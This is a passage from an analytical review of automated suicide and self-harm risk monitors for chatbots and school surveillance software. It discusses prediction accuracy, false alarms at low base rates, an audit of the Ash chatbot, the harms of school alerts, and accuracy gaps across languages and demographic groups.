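The case-control results look much better, but the design tends to exaggerate accuracy. As in some of the depression studies, the groups can be too easy to tell apart. One study compared healthy volunteers with people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt.

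In the cohort studies, the software classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. The choice of threshold explains part of this. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the highest-scoring 5% of people. By contrast, a Swedish model for outpatients aged 9 to 18 found 84% of later cases, but it also flagged about half of the patients who came to no harm.

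The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was only 0.69 for suicide. McHugh and colleagues had calculated 0.68 for suicidal thoughts alone. The two reviews cover different people, so the similarity may be partly chance, but it gives little reason to think that large models have solved the problem.

Spittal and colleagues also concluded that the software was no better than risk scales, the questionnaires and checklists that clinicians have used for decades. They based this on earlier reviews of the scales, not on tests of both methods in the same patients. They rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, with 26 at high risk and 24 at unclear risk. Weak methods usually make a model look more accurate than it is, so the software's true accuracy may be lower than reported. They judged the software too inaccurate to use for screening people for risk or deciding who should get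 treatment.

Nearly all of these models used health records, insurance claims or national registers, which contain data such as diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions. A few also used clinicians' notes. Spittal and colleagues list no study that used people's own messages or posts, so their review doesn't directly test chatbot monitors. A chatbot monitor has the current conversation but usually no medical history, and it could predict better or worse than the models in the review. Results from the text monitors described so far don't show which, because researchers did not score those monitors against later deaths or hospital treatment.

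### Why two other reviews report better results

Liu and colleagues pooled 42 studies of 1.4 million people aged 11 to 20. The models had an AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts, 0.79 for non-suicidal self-injury and 0.77 for suicidal ideation. For suicide attempts, their sensitivity was 0.80 and their specificity was 0.83.

*Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?* (Wen, Luo and Wang, 2026) pooled 12 studies covering 33,366 people. The AUC was 0.75 across all 19 models and 0.85 with only one model from each study. The AUCs in both reviews are therefore higher than the 0.69 for suicide, but not always higher than the 0.80 for hospital-treated self-harm.

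Much of the difference comes from what the models had to predict. Sixteen of the studies in Liu and colleagues' review combined suicidal thoughts and attempts into one outcome. A teenager who reports feeling hopeless is quite likely to report suicidal thoughts too, so a model can predict the thoughts from the hopelessness without being able to predict a death.

Many of the models also didn't predict future behavior. Ten of the 12 self-injury studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at about the same time. Wen and colleagues point out that such a model identifies people who are injuring themselves now or did so recently, but doesn't forecast who will start. That can still be useful in a school or clinic, where people often hide self-injury.

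The adolescent review has a similar weakness, though this is less clear from its text. The text counts 22 prospective cohort studies (which follow people forward in time) and seven retrospective ones, but the table of studies lists seven prospective and 22 retrospective. Some of the retrospective studies may not have followed anyone over time. For example, the table lists a survey of 13,304 young people in western China as a retrospective cohort, but its title calls it cross-sectional.

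Only five of the adolescent studies and none of the self-injury studies tested their models on new groups of people. The others used people from the same dataset they had built the models on, where a model can do well by learning the peculiarities of one school or clinic. Liu and colleagues rated 92 of their 104 models at high risk of bias, most often because of the statistical analysis. At least seven of the 12 self-injury studies had a high risk of bias in some respect.

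Some samples also contained a far higher proportion of cases than any ordinary service would see. In one study of depressed adolescents, 2,154 of 2,300 had thought about or attempted suicide, so about 94% of random flags would have been correct.

The higher sensitivity for attempts is also partly due to where the threshold was set. The adolescent models flagged 80% of the cases and 17% of the non-cases, so a case was about 4.7 times as likely as a non-case to be flagged. In the cohort studies of self-harm that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, it was about nine times as likely. A flag was therefore stronger evidence in that review, although its conclusions sound more pessimistic and a smaller share of the cases were flagged.

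Neither review is about chatbot messages. Ten of the self-injury studies used clinical and questionnaire data, one used brain imaging and one used recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The adolescent studies drew mainly on school surveys, clinics and registries.

### Guidelines on risk categories

Clinicians have long sorted patients into low, medium and high risk. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, says staff should not use risk scales or these categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. NHS England calls the continued use of fixed categories "unacceptable".

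NHS England says that 80% of people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. The ratings could still contain some information. If staff gave that rating to 95% of all their patients, the remaining 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, and their risk would be nearly five times that of the other patients. But a service that looked after only its high-risk patients would neglect most of the people who go on to die by suicide.

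The labels can also harm patients. Teismann and colleagues warn that a patient with a low rating may get no follow-up, while one with a high rating may have trauma therapy postponed or lose some freedom of movement. Under the English guidance, staff should instead talk with each patient about what makes them more or less safe and write a safety plan together. Teismann and colleagues report that when a mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with a similar approach, repeat visits for suicide attempts fell by 35%. Other changes at the service could have contributed to the fall.

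The English position has critics. According to *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), the evidence review behind NICE's advice on prediction models included only two studies, though Spittal and colleagues' review now gives the advice much broader support. In *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025) welcome the end of risk categories but object that NHS England still requires a "risk formulation", a written account of what raises and lowers a patient's risk.

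American practice is more favourable to screening and risk categories. The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to veterans, screens its patients every year with the Columbia scale. Patients receive a full evaluation if they have thought in the past month about how to attempt suicide or have shown suicidal behaviour in the past three months, according to *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*. Clinicians then use a table that links levels of risk to recommended treatment, according to *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk*. But *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* reports that the working group behind the 2024 guideline for veterans and serving personnel found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against screening programmes as a way to reduce suicide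 attempts or deaths.

None of this guidance was written for chatbot companies. But if a company sold an English clinic a monitor that rated patients as low, medium or high risk, it would be selling ratings that NICE tells clinicians not to use to decide who gets care.

### What a flag can be good for without prediction

A defender of monitoring can argue that the student's message matters because she is in distress tonight and may want help, whether or not it predicts suicide. McHugh and colleagues argue nearly the same about clinicians, who they say should ask about suicidal thoughts to learn how a patient feels, rather than to predict a death. Teismann and colleagues add that many suicidal patients want someone to talk to them about these thoughts in detail, and compare suicidal thoughts to chest pain, which doctors investigate and treat without first predicting who will die.

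I find no good answer to this argument where the response is an offer of help.

Whether a flag is correct depends on the reply it triggers. If the student wanted to talk to someone that evening, the flag was right, even if she would never have attempted suicide. An operator could measure this by asking people who saw an offer of help whether they wanted it. It can't be measured in a prediction study, where she would count as a false alarm even if the help kept her alive. The argument is weaker when she can't refuse the response, such as a call to the police, because whether overriding her wishes is justified depends partly on what would happen otherwise.

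Another defence of prediction is that it can be applied to groups. Spittal and colleagues cite a study of patients at American mental health clinics in which the 5% with the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. Only about 0.3% of the flags for suicide were correct, so a high score was very weak evidence that any one patient would die by suicide. But offering that group a modest programme of calls and follow-up could still do some good. In a simulation they describe, such a programme could be cost-effective if the prediction model had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of only 17%. At the same specificity, cognitive behavioural therapy could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of 36%.

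Spittal and colleagues object that most of the help would go to people who may not need it, while more than half of the future cases would get none. This objection is strong when a service could help everyone, for example by showing a helpline number or fully assessing every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm. It is weaker when help is scarce. If a service has enough counsellors for one patient in 20, choosing patients at random would reach about 5% of those who will die by suicide, while choosing by score would have reached 48% in the American study. But those scores came from medical records, so a chatbot company would have to show that scores based on messages identify future cases anywhere near as well.

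## False alarms and missed cases when risk is rare

Most people who use a chatbot in a given week write nothing about suicide, so a monitor has far more people to flag by mistake than to flag correctly. Even a monitor that only has to recognise suicidal talk, without predicting anything, can be right about 99% of users and still be wrong in most of its flags.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

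### How many flags are correct

Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% checks those million users. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 true cases and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 flags are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 12%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer for any monitor and any base rate:

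PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of all users who are true cases and are flagged. The bottom adds the share who are flagged but are not cases. Here the fraction is 0.00135 / (0.00135 + 0.009985), or 0.119.

There are about 666 non-cases for every case, and this monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a case as a non-case (90% against 1%), so it raises about 90 correct flags for every 666 false ones. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to be 666 times as likely to flag a case as a non-case. That would take better specificity, because even a monitor that caught all 1,500 cases would be right in only 13% of its flags if it still flagged 1% of non-cases.

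| Monitor | True flags | False flags | Missed cases | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 80% | 1,350 | 199,700 | 150 | 0.7% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 150 | 57% |
| 90% and 99%, then a second stage with 95% and 95% | 1,283 | 499 | 217 | 72% |

The monitor in the first row has the same sensitivity and specificity as the example in which 82% of flags were correct when half the conversations showed risk. At ChatGPT's base rate, less than 1% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

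The last row shows a cascade, in which a second monitor checks only the 11,335 users the first one flagged. True cases are no longer rare in this group, and a specificity of 95% is enough to remove most of the false flags. The second monitor also misses about 68 true cases, which lowers the cascade's overall sensitivity to 85.5%.

This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. They probably don't, because they read the same words. If a classifier mistakes a farewell note in a novel for a real one, an LLM is more likely than usual to make the same mistake. If the second monitor cleared only 70% of the first one's false flags instead of 95%, about 30% of the remaining flags would be correct, not 72%.

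OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off in a footnote to its estimate: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain because OpenAI has to detect these conversations to count them. Suppose a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flagged exactly 0.15% of users. About two-thirds of those flags would be false, and the true figure would be below 0.06%. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but its post doesn't describe a correction or give the detection system's accuracy. The post warns that the estimates "may change materially" as OpenAI's methods improve. If the true figure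 were half of 0.15%, 6% of the flags from the monitor with 99% specificity would be correct, instead of 12%.

When a monitor scores each message separately, an even larger share of its flags are wrong. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that base rate, only about 4% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. A person who sends many messages is also more likely to be falsely flagged at least once.

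How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it does little harm, but having a person read each flagged conversation takes far more work. For a service with 100 million weekly users, the 99%-specific monitor would produce about 1.1 million flags a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take roughly 2,400 full-time staff. The cascade in the table would reduce that to about 370.

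### Why missed cases are harder to count

An operator only has to read some flagged conversations to estimate how many are false alarms. A random sample of 200 flags from the 99%-specific monitor would contain about 24 correct ones, enough for a rough estimate of its positive predictive value.

The monitor's missed cases are among the 988,665 users it didn't flag. Of these users, 150 are true cases, or about one in 6,600. Someone who read the conversations of 1,000 of them would most likely find no missed cases, so finding none in a sample of that size doesn't show that the monitor misses few cases or none.

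If a check of *n* randomly chosen users finds no missed cases, we can be 95% confident that missed cases make up less than 3/*n* of all users. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a share *p* of users are missed cases, the chance that the sample includes none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For a sample of 1,000 unflagged users, the upper limit is 0.3%. Across all unflagged users, that is nearly 3,000 people, about twice the 1,500 true cases that OpenAI's estimate implies. The sample would therefore be consistent with a monitor that missed every case.

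A useful estimate of a monitor's sensitivity requires many true cases. To be confident that the monitor misses less than 5% of true cases, an operator would need to find about 60 of them and see that the monitor had flagged them all. At a base rate of 0.15%, that means reading a week of conversations from about 40,000 users. If the monitor had missed any of those cases, the operator would need to read even more.

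Operators can reduce the work by having clinicians read only the conversations that a second monitor flags and the first one didn't. But this leaves out the cases that both monitors missed.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

Stamatis and colleagues used both methods to look for cases that Ash, the mental-health chatbot, had missed. In their two samples of 10,000 conversations, the LLM judge flagged 576 in September, when a flag required one vote out of four, and 224 in December, when it required three. Ash's safety classifier had already flagged 456 of these 800 conversations. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80, so the classifier had missed at least that many.

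In 77 of those 80 conversations, the chatbot had given the user crisis resources, such as the 988 line. The classifier and the chatbot work separately, and a user gets help if either one detects the risk.

The three remaining conversations involved self-injury, not suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" near the end. In another, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no helpline. In the third, it talked the user out of self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, though the user had received them a week earlier. The user later said in feedback that the urge to cut had gone away after the conversation. The audit still counts this conversation as a failure because it measures only whether users received resources.

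Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of 800 flagged conversations. But many of those conversations were false alarms, and the classifier had already worked in 456 of the 800. The chatbot failed in 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, or almost 4%.

In a blinded review of 600 random conversations, clinicians found six cases, or 1%, which suggests roughly 200 in the full 20,000. If the classifier missed at least 80 of those 200, its sensitivity was at most about 60%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the total could plausibly have been as high as 430, but even then the classifier would have missed nearly a fifth. Ash's good result therefore seems to depend heavily on the chatbot.

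At the three-vote threshold, the LLM judge flagged all six true cases in the random sample. The confidence interval for its sensitivity still has a lower bound of 54%, because a judge that caught only 54% of cases would catch six out of six about once in 40 tries. Six of its 11 flags were correct, for a positive predictive value of 55%. The other five were false flags among 594 non-cases, for a specificity of 99.2%. If the judge were equally accurate for ChatGPT's users, at a base rate of 0.15%, only about 15% of its flags would be correct. Much of the difference between 55% and 15% arises because people on a mental-health chatbot are more likely to talk about suicide.

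Stamatis and colleagues also applied the rule of three. No at-risk person in the 600 conversations went without crisis resources, so they put the upper limit on such failures at 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. In 20,000 conversations, that allows for up to 100 failures, or half of the estimated 200 true cases.

They also give a much lower estimate of three to about five and a half failures in the 20,000 conversations. They divided the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, first 100% and then 54%. This works only if the chatbot responds equally well to the cases the judge misses and the cases it catches. Hints too indirect for the judge to catch are probably harder for the chatbot to recognise too, so the estimate may be too low.

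There were no failures among the 318 September conversations with only one or two votes, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only 276 September conversations went to clinicians, so clinicians can't have read all 318. The rest counted as successes because the classifier had flagged them, which would have brought up a banner. Counting them this way fits the audit's definition of a failure, but it doesn't show what clinicians would have found.

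Staff at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, led the study. Four of its six authors work there, and a fifth received research funding from the company. The blinded review makes it less likely that hopes for good results affected the labels. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Users who didn't agree may write about risk differently, and the audit can't measure how often Ash misses risk in their conversations.

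### What false alarms cost in schools

Chatbot companies publish little about the effects of their false alarms. The effects are better documented in American schools, where journalists have obtained records of flags and interviewed the students and staff involved. Thousands of school districts use software such as Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write or search for on school accounts and laptops. The software flags signs of self-harm, and usually of violence and bullying as well.

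*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) studied the websites of 14 companies that sell such services. Twelve companies said they monitor students around the clock. Ten said they use AI to flag students' activity, but only six reported having a team of people who check the flags.

Gaggle, one of the companies with human reviewers, uses a cascade with people as the second stage. According to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*, an investigation for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an algorithm picks out possible signs of danger and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's staff. The staff alert the school if they think the issue might be serious, and phone school officials if danger seems imminent.

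Many of the flags that reach schools are still false. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The records also cover other problems, such as suspected nudity in a photography class's pictures, so the share of false alarms for suicide alone could be higher or lower. The district said it later changed the settings to reduce false alarms.

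Few other districts have published such counts, and Lurye reports that the companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates. A 2021 Baltimore Sun article, republished by Government Technology, gives a partial count for Baltimore. After March 2021, the city's schools received 786 alerts from GoGuardian Beacon. Clinicians responded to 401 of them, and school police visited homes 12 times. Nine students went to an emergency room and 12 to a crisis centre, so about one alert in 37 led to urgent care. Some of the other alerts may also have been correct, since a student can need a counsellor without needing a hospital. At least two of the nine emergency patients had never had any mental health care, which suggests that the software found some students whom nobody else had.

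#### Staff time

Someone has to handle each alert, often a counsellor who could be helping students who have already asked for help. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) summarises a New York Times investigation in a Missouri school district. The district's director of counselling spent about a quarter of his working hours on alerts, and other counsellors spent about a third. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts triggered by students researching suicide for a class.

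The burden seems lighter in Vancouver, Washington, where a counsellor told Bryan and Lurye about receiving three or four Gaggle alerts about students a month. The district pays $328,036 for three years of the service, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a study of such software for the research organisation RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors.

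Some school staff think even a false alarm can be useful. In Vancouver, where monitoring flagged about 10% of students in one year, a high school counsellor said alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. That may be a benefit, but a school could also arrange such meetings without reading students' private writing.

#### Police and involuntary hospitalisation

False alarms do the most harm when the response is forceful. The Missouri investigation describes a 16-year-old girl whose family woke in the middle of the night to find police at their home because the software had flagged a poem she had written years earlier. She was not in danger, but the visit shook her. Her mother said the school counsellor felt she had to call the police, because she could not have forgiven herself if the girl had come to harm.

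RAND researchers who interviewed school staff and parents wrote in Time in 2024 that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police at weekends and on holidays, when counsellors are off duty. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, 44% of teachers said monitoring had led to police contacting students. That figure covers all kinds of alerts, including threats of violence.

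The head of Baltimore's school police said that officers show parents the alert and ask to see the student, and that parents are usually grateful. Officers had taken a student to an emergency room only once, at the parents' request. But the chair of a parents' advisory board objected that an armed officer at the door can look like a punishment.

In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Lurye reports that they led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under a state law that lets the authorities order a mental health evaluation against a person's will. That's about one case for every seven alerts, whereas in Baltimore one alert in 37 led to urgent care of any kind. The difference could reflect different students, different software or a different attitude to risk, and the Florida district did not comment. Some of the 72 children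 may have been in serious danger. For any who weren't, a false alarm led to an involuntary evaluation, which a lawyer told Lurye many children remember as traumatic.

In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle's software flagged a racist joke about killing people, and she spent the night in a cell. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". He said the aim is to step in before a problem reaches the police, though Gaggle may ask them for a welfare check in the rare cases when no one at a school answers. Lightspeed's chief of staff said its software helps schools to be "proactive rather than punitive".

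#### Revealing private information

A flag can also harm a student by revealing something unrelated to the risk. Bryan and Lurye read flagged documents from Vancouver's schools in which at least six students had written about being gay, being transgender or struggling with their gender. The alerts may have revealed this to school officials for the first time. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. In both places, the alerts could have caused this harm even if they were right about the students' distress.

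It's hard to know how often monitoring software outs LGBTQ students. Education Week (2022) describes a survey in which 13% of students at monitored schools said the software had outed them or an LGBTQ student they knew. Many students can know the same person, so the share of LGBTQ students it has outed could be much lower.

Storing the flagged material creates another risk. The Seattle Times and the Associated Press could read almost 3,500 unredacted student documents because the Vancouver district accidentally sent them links that needed no password. Gaggle has since begun requiring a login to view the screenshots after 72 hours. It says emergency contacts need quick access before then, often on their phones late at night.

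#### Why schools keep the software

School officials often point to students they believe the software saved. In EdTech Magazine (2025), a Colorado district describes a student who had scheduled a goodbye note to go out at 3:30 p.m., after the student had left school. Staff saw the alert and got the student help before the end of the day. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The counselling director in Missouri is reluctant to switch the software off even in the summer holidays, because someone could die.

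The note in Colorado is strong evidence that monitoring can help a student in serious danger, but cases like it don't show how often the software helps or how many students it misses. The RAND researchers found no study that had followed up flagged students to see whether they were at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software didn't flag. Bryan and Lurye add that no independent research shows that the software lowers suicide rates. Their reporting and the RAND article date from 2024 and 2025, but such evidence is still needed. In *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, Ray and Boitey (2026) argue that companies should have to publish error rates and independent tests before a school adopts their products.

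### Whether people write less when someone is watching

Monitoring can also cause missed cases, because people who know about it may stop writing about their problems. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, about half of students said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew someone was monitoring them. Among students with a learning difference or physical disability, the figure was over 60%. According to Education Week, about 80% said they were more careful online.

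A girl in Oklahoma told Bryan and Lurye that after she found out about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The counsellor in Vancouver said Gaggle is good at catching suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them.

An audit of conversations can't count the students who avoid the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the students who write about suicide, but half of those who would have written about it now keep it to themselves or use their own phones. The monitor then catches only 45% of the original group, while its measured sensitivity stays at 90%. It might even appear to be working, because the number of alerts would fall.

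The true size of the effect is unknown. The survey asked students in general, not students at risk, and people may misreport how much they hold back. The effect could also be smaller for a chatbot that responds to a flag by showing a helpline number than for a school that responds by calling the student out of class. Some people write more because they know someone will read it. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to get messages to school staff. The former superintendent said this was the student's way of asking for help.

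## Differences in accuracy between languages and groups of people

A monitor's overall accuracy can hide large differences in how well it works for different groups of people. Suppose 90% of the true cases on a service are in English. A monitor that catches 95% of those cases but only 45% of the others still has an overall sensitivity of 90%.

### Three kinds of unequal accuracy

A monitor can be worse for one group than another in three ways. It can miss a larger share of the group's true cases (lower sensitivity). It can flag a larger share of the group's non-cases (a higher false-alarm rate). Or the same score can correspond to different levels of risk, so that 0.7 indicates a high risk in one group and a modest risk in another.

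If true cases are more common in one group, only a perfect monitor can be equal in all three ways. Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% checks two groups of 10,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 45 |
| False flags | 98 | about 100 |
| Share of flags correct | 65% | 31% |

The error rates are identical, but a flag in group B is much less likely to be correct. To make flags equally reliable in both groups, the operator would have to cut the false flags in group B from about 100 to about 25, and the false-alarm rates would then differ by a factor of four. Raising the threshold for group B would do this, but the monitor would then miss more of the 50 true cases.

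The same is true of scores. Suppose the scores are true probabilities in both groups, so each group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Suppose also that the average score for cases, *a*, is the same in both groups, as is the average score for non-cases, *b*. Then *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = *p* in each group. If the base rates differ, this can hold for both groups only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which means the monitor is perfect.

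Base rates differ between groups, and how the groups rank depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities* cites a finding that 22% of Latinos, 18% of Asians, 16% of African Americans and 14% of White people had high distress during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ranking is different for recorded suicides. In *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021) found that 2.65 of every 10,000 mental health visits by White patients were followed by a suicide within 90 days, compared with 0.56 for Black patients.

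Operators therefore have to choose which inequality to accept, and the choice should depend on how they respond to a flag. A police visit, for example, can be more dangerous for some groups than for others.

### Who is in the training data

Training reduces a model's total error across all its examples, so a group that supplies 5% of them has little influence on what the model learns. Social media samples lean towards women and young people. Only eight of the 18 suicide studies that García-Martínez and colleagues reviewed reported basic demographics. Where studies gave participants' gender, women and girls generally made up 63% to 100% of the sample, and several samples were largely teenagers or young adults. Men are much more likely to die by suicide, although women report more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. A model trained on these samples may have had very little writing to learn from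 by older men, the group it is most important to recognise.

The imbalance was smaller in the depression studies that Phiri and colleagues pooled, where 58% of participants were female. But only seven of the 36 studies reported sex, so nobody can check whether the software in the other 29 works as well for men as for women.

Some groups are almost absent from validation samples. According to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the validation sample for one health-record model included 77,973 patients, none of whom were reported as American Indian or Alaska Native.

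### How people express depression

More data from a group helps only if it contains a signal that the model can find. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. White participants with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but equally often whether or not they were depressed. Language about worthlessness, self-criticism and being an outsider was also associated with depression only in White participants.

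The predictions of a model trained on White participants' posts had a correlation of 0.39 with the PHQ-9 depression scores of other White participants, but only 0.13 with those of Black participants. By the usual conversion, these are AUCs of about 0.73 and 0.57. A model trained on a similar amount of text from Black participants also reached only 0.13 for Black participants, compared with 0.20 for White participants. Unrepresentative training data therefore can't fully explain the lower accuracy for Black participants.

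Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features the study didn't measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objected that the result may have more to do with Facebook than with how Black people express depression. People who expect prejudice have good reason to keep depression out of public posts, and may be more open in a private chat. The models were also old and had little context.

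A small later study gives this objection some support. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested GPT-4o-mini on transcripts of interviews about participants' mental health. Its balanced accuracy was 0.84 for African American participants and 0.66 for White ones, the reverse of the gap on Facebook. But only nine of the African American participants were depressed, so the result could easily change with a larger sample.

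### Who labels the text

African American Vernacular English is a dialect with its own grammar, as in "she a nurse" or "I be out every Friday". *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion software on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of the dialect. Only African American annotators who spoke the dialect decided which emotions those tweets expressed.

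SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often, but its false-alarm rate for anger was still 2.8 times as high for tweets in the dialect. Swearing seems to be part of the reason, because it influenced the software and the outside annotators more than it influenced the dialect's own speakers, who could presumably tell banter from an insult. The software's labels for joy, anger and disgust also matched the outside annotators' labels more closely than the speakers' labels, so an evaluation that used only the outsiders' labels would have overstated its accuracy.

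The result for sadness may matter more for a suicide monitor. SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often in the dialect tweets as in the others, and the other leading models missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. Some of this gap could come from the labelling, because only dialect speakers, who generally saw more emotion, labelled the dialect tweets, while all the annotators labelled the others. This difference can't explain the false anger, because labelling more tweets as angry leaves fewer that a model could wrongly flag. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and the labels are readers' judgements, not the writers' own.

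### Which outcomes get recorded

Models that use health records depend on what clinics and coroners record. Coley and colleagues tested two such models on visits to seven American health systems. When set to flag the 10% of visits with the highest scores, one model flagged 62% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, 28% among patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, and 10% among Black patients. The last figure is imprecise (confidence interval 0% to 23%) because only 65 visits by Black patients in the whole dataset preceded a suicide.

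The model ranked Black patients by risk better than you would expect from the 10%. *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for White patients. Much of the gap in sensitivity may therefore have come from a threshold that was too high for a group with few recorded suicides and probably lower scores. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the ranking was poor, with an AUC of 0.60.

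Coley and colleagues suggested that people who struggle to get care have less informative records, and that officials may record some suicides as accidents. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined American deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded either as suicide or as an injury of undetermined intent. Compared with White people, Black people had 2.4 times the odds of being in the undetermined group, which probably includes some suicides. If a model correctly warned of one of those suicides, its evaluation would count the warning as a false alarm.

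Recorded cases are still scarce. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, a more recent test of health-record models, sensitivity was zero for Black patients in some settings. One of the test sets included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, so sensitivity there could only be 0% or 100%.

### Sex, age and neurodivergence

In the interviews that Junias and colleagues used, 67% of GPT-4o-mini's depression flags were correct for women and only 38% for men. Part of the gap arises because depression was more common among the women (27%) than the men (19%). But the reported sensitivity and balanced accuracy also imply that the model wrongly flagged about 36% of men without depression and 23% of women without it, so its flags would have been less reliable for men even if depression had been equally common in both groups.

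Models may also react to a stated identity. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) cites a test of ten LLMs on mental health tasks. The models generally did well across gender and age, but their performance varied with religion and nationality.

Bias in language models can depend on the language. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven LLMs emergency calls that differed only in details such as the gender, race or religious appearance of a person involved. Bias appeared mainly when the severity of the incident was unclear. Gender bias was much larger in Mandarin and race bias was larger in English, so an audit in one language could miss a problem in the other. Dispatch is a different task from monitoring distress, but hints of suicidal thoughts are often ambiguous too, so monitors might show similar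 bias.

There is less evidence on age and neurodivergence, and it comes from other kinds of monitor. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) found that LLMs showed more promise at detecting language that young people find toxic when given details such as the young person's age and gender. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector of AI-written text was significantly more likely to flag posts by people who were probably autistic. A distress monitor might likewise misread an unusually flat or formal style, but neither study tested a distress monitor.

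### Languages and translation

Most mental health datasets are in English. An operator who wants to monitor conversations in another language can use a multilingual model directly, translate the text into English first, or train on local examples.

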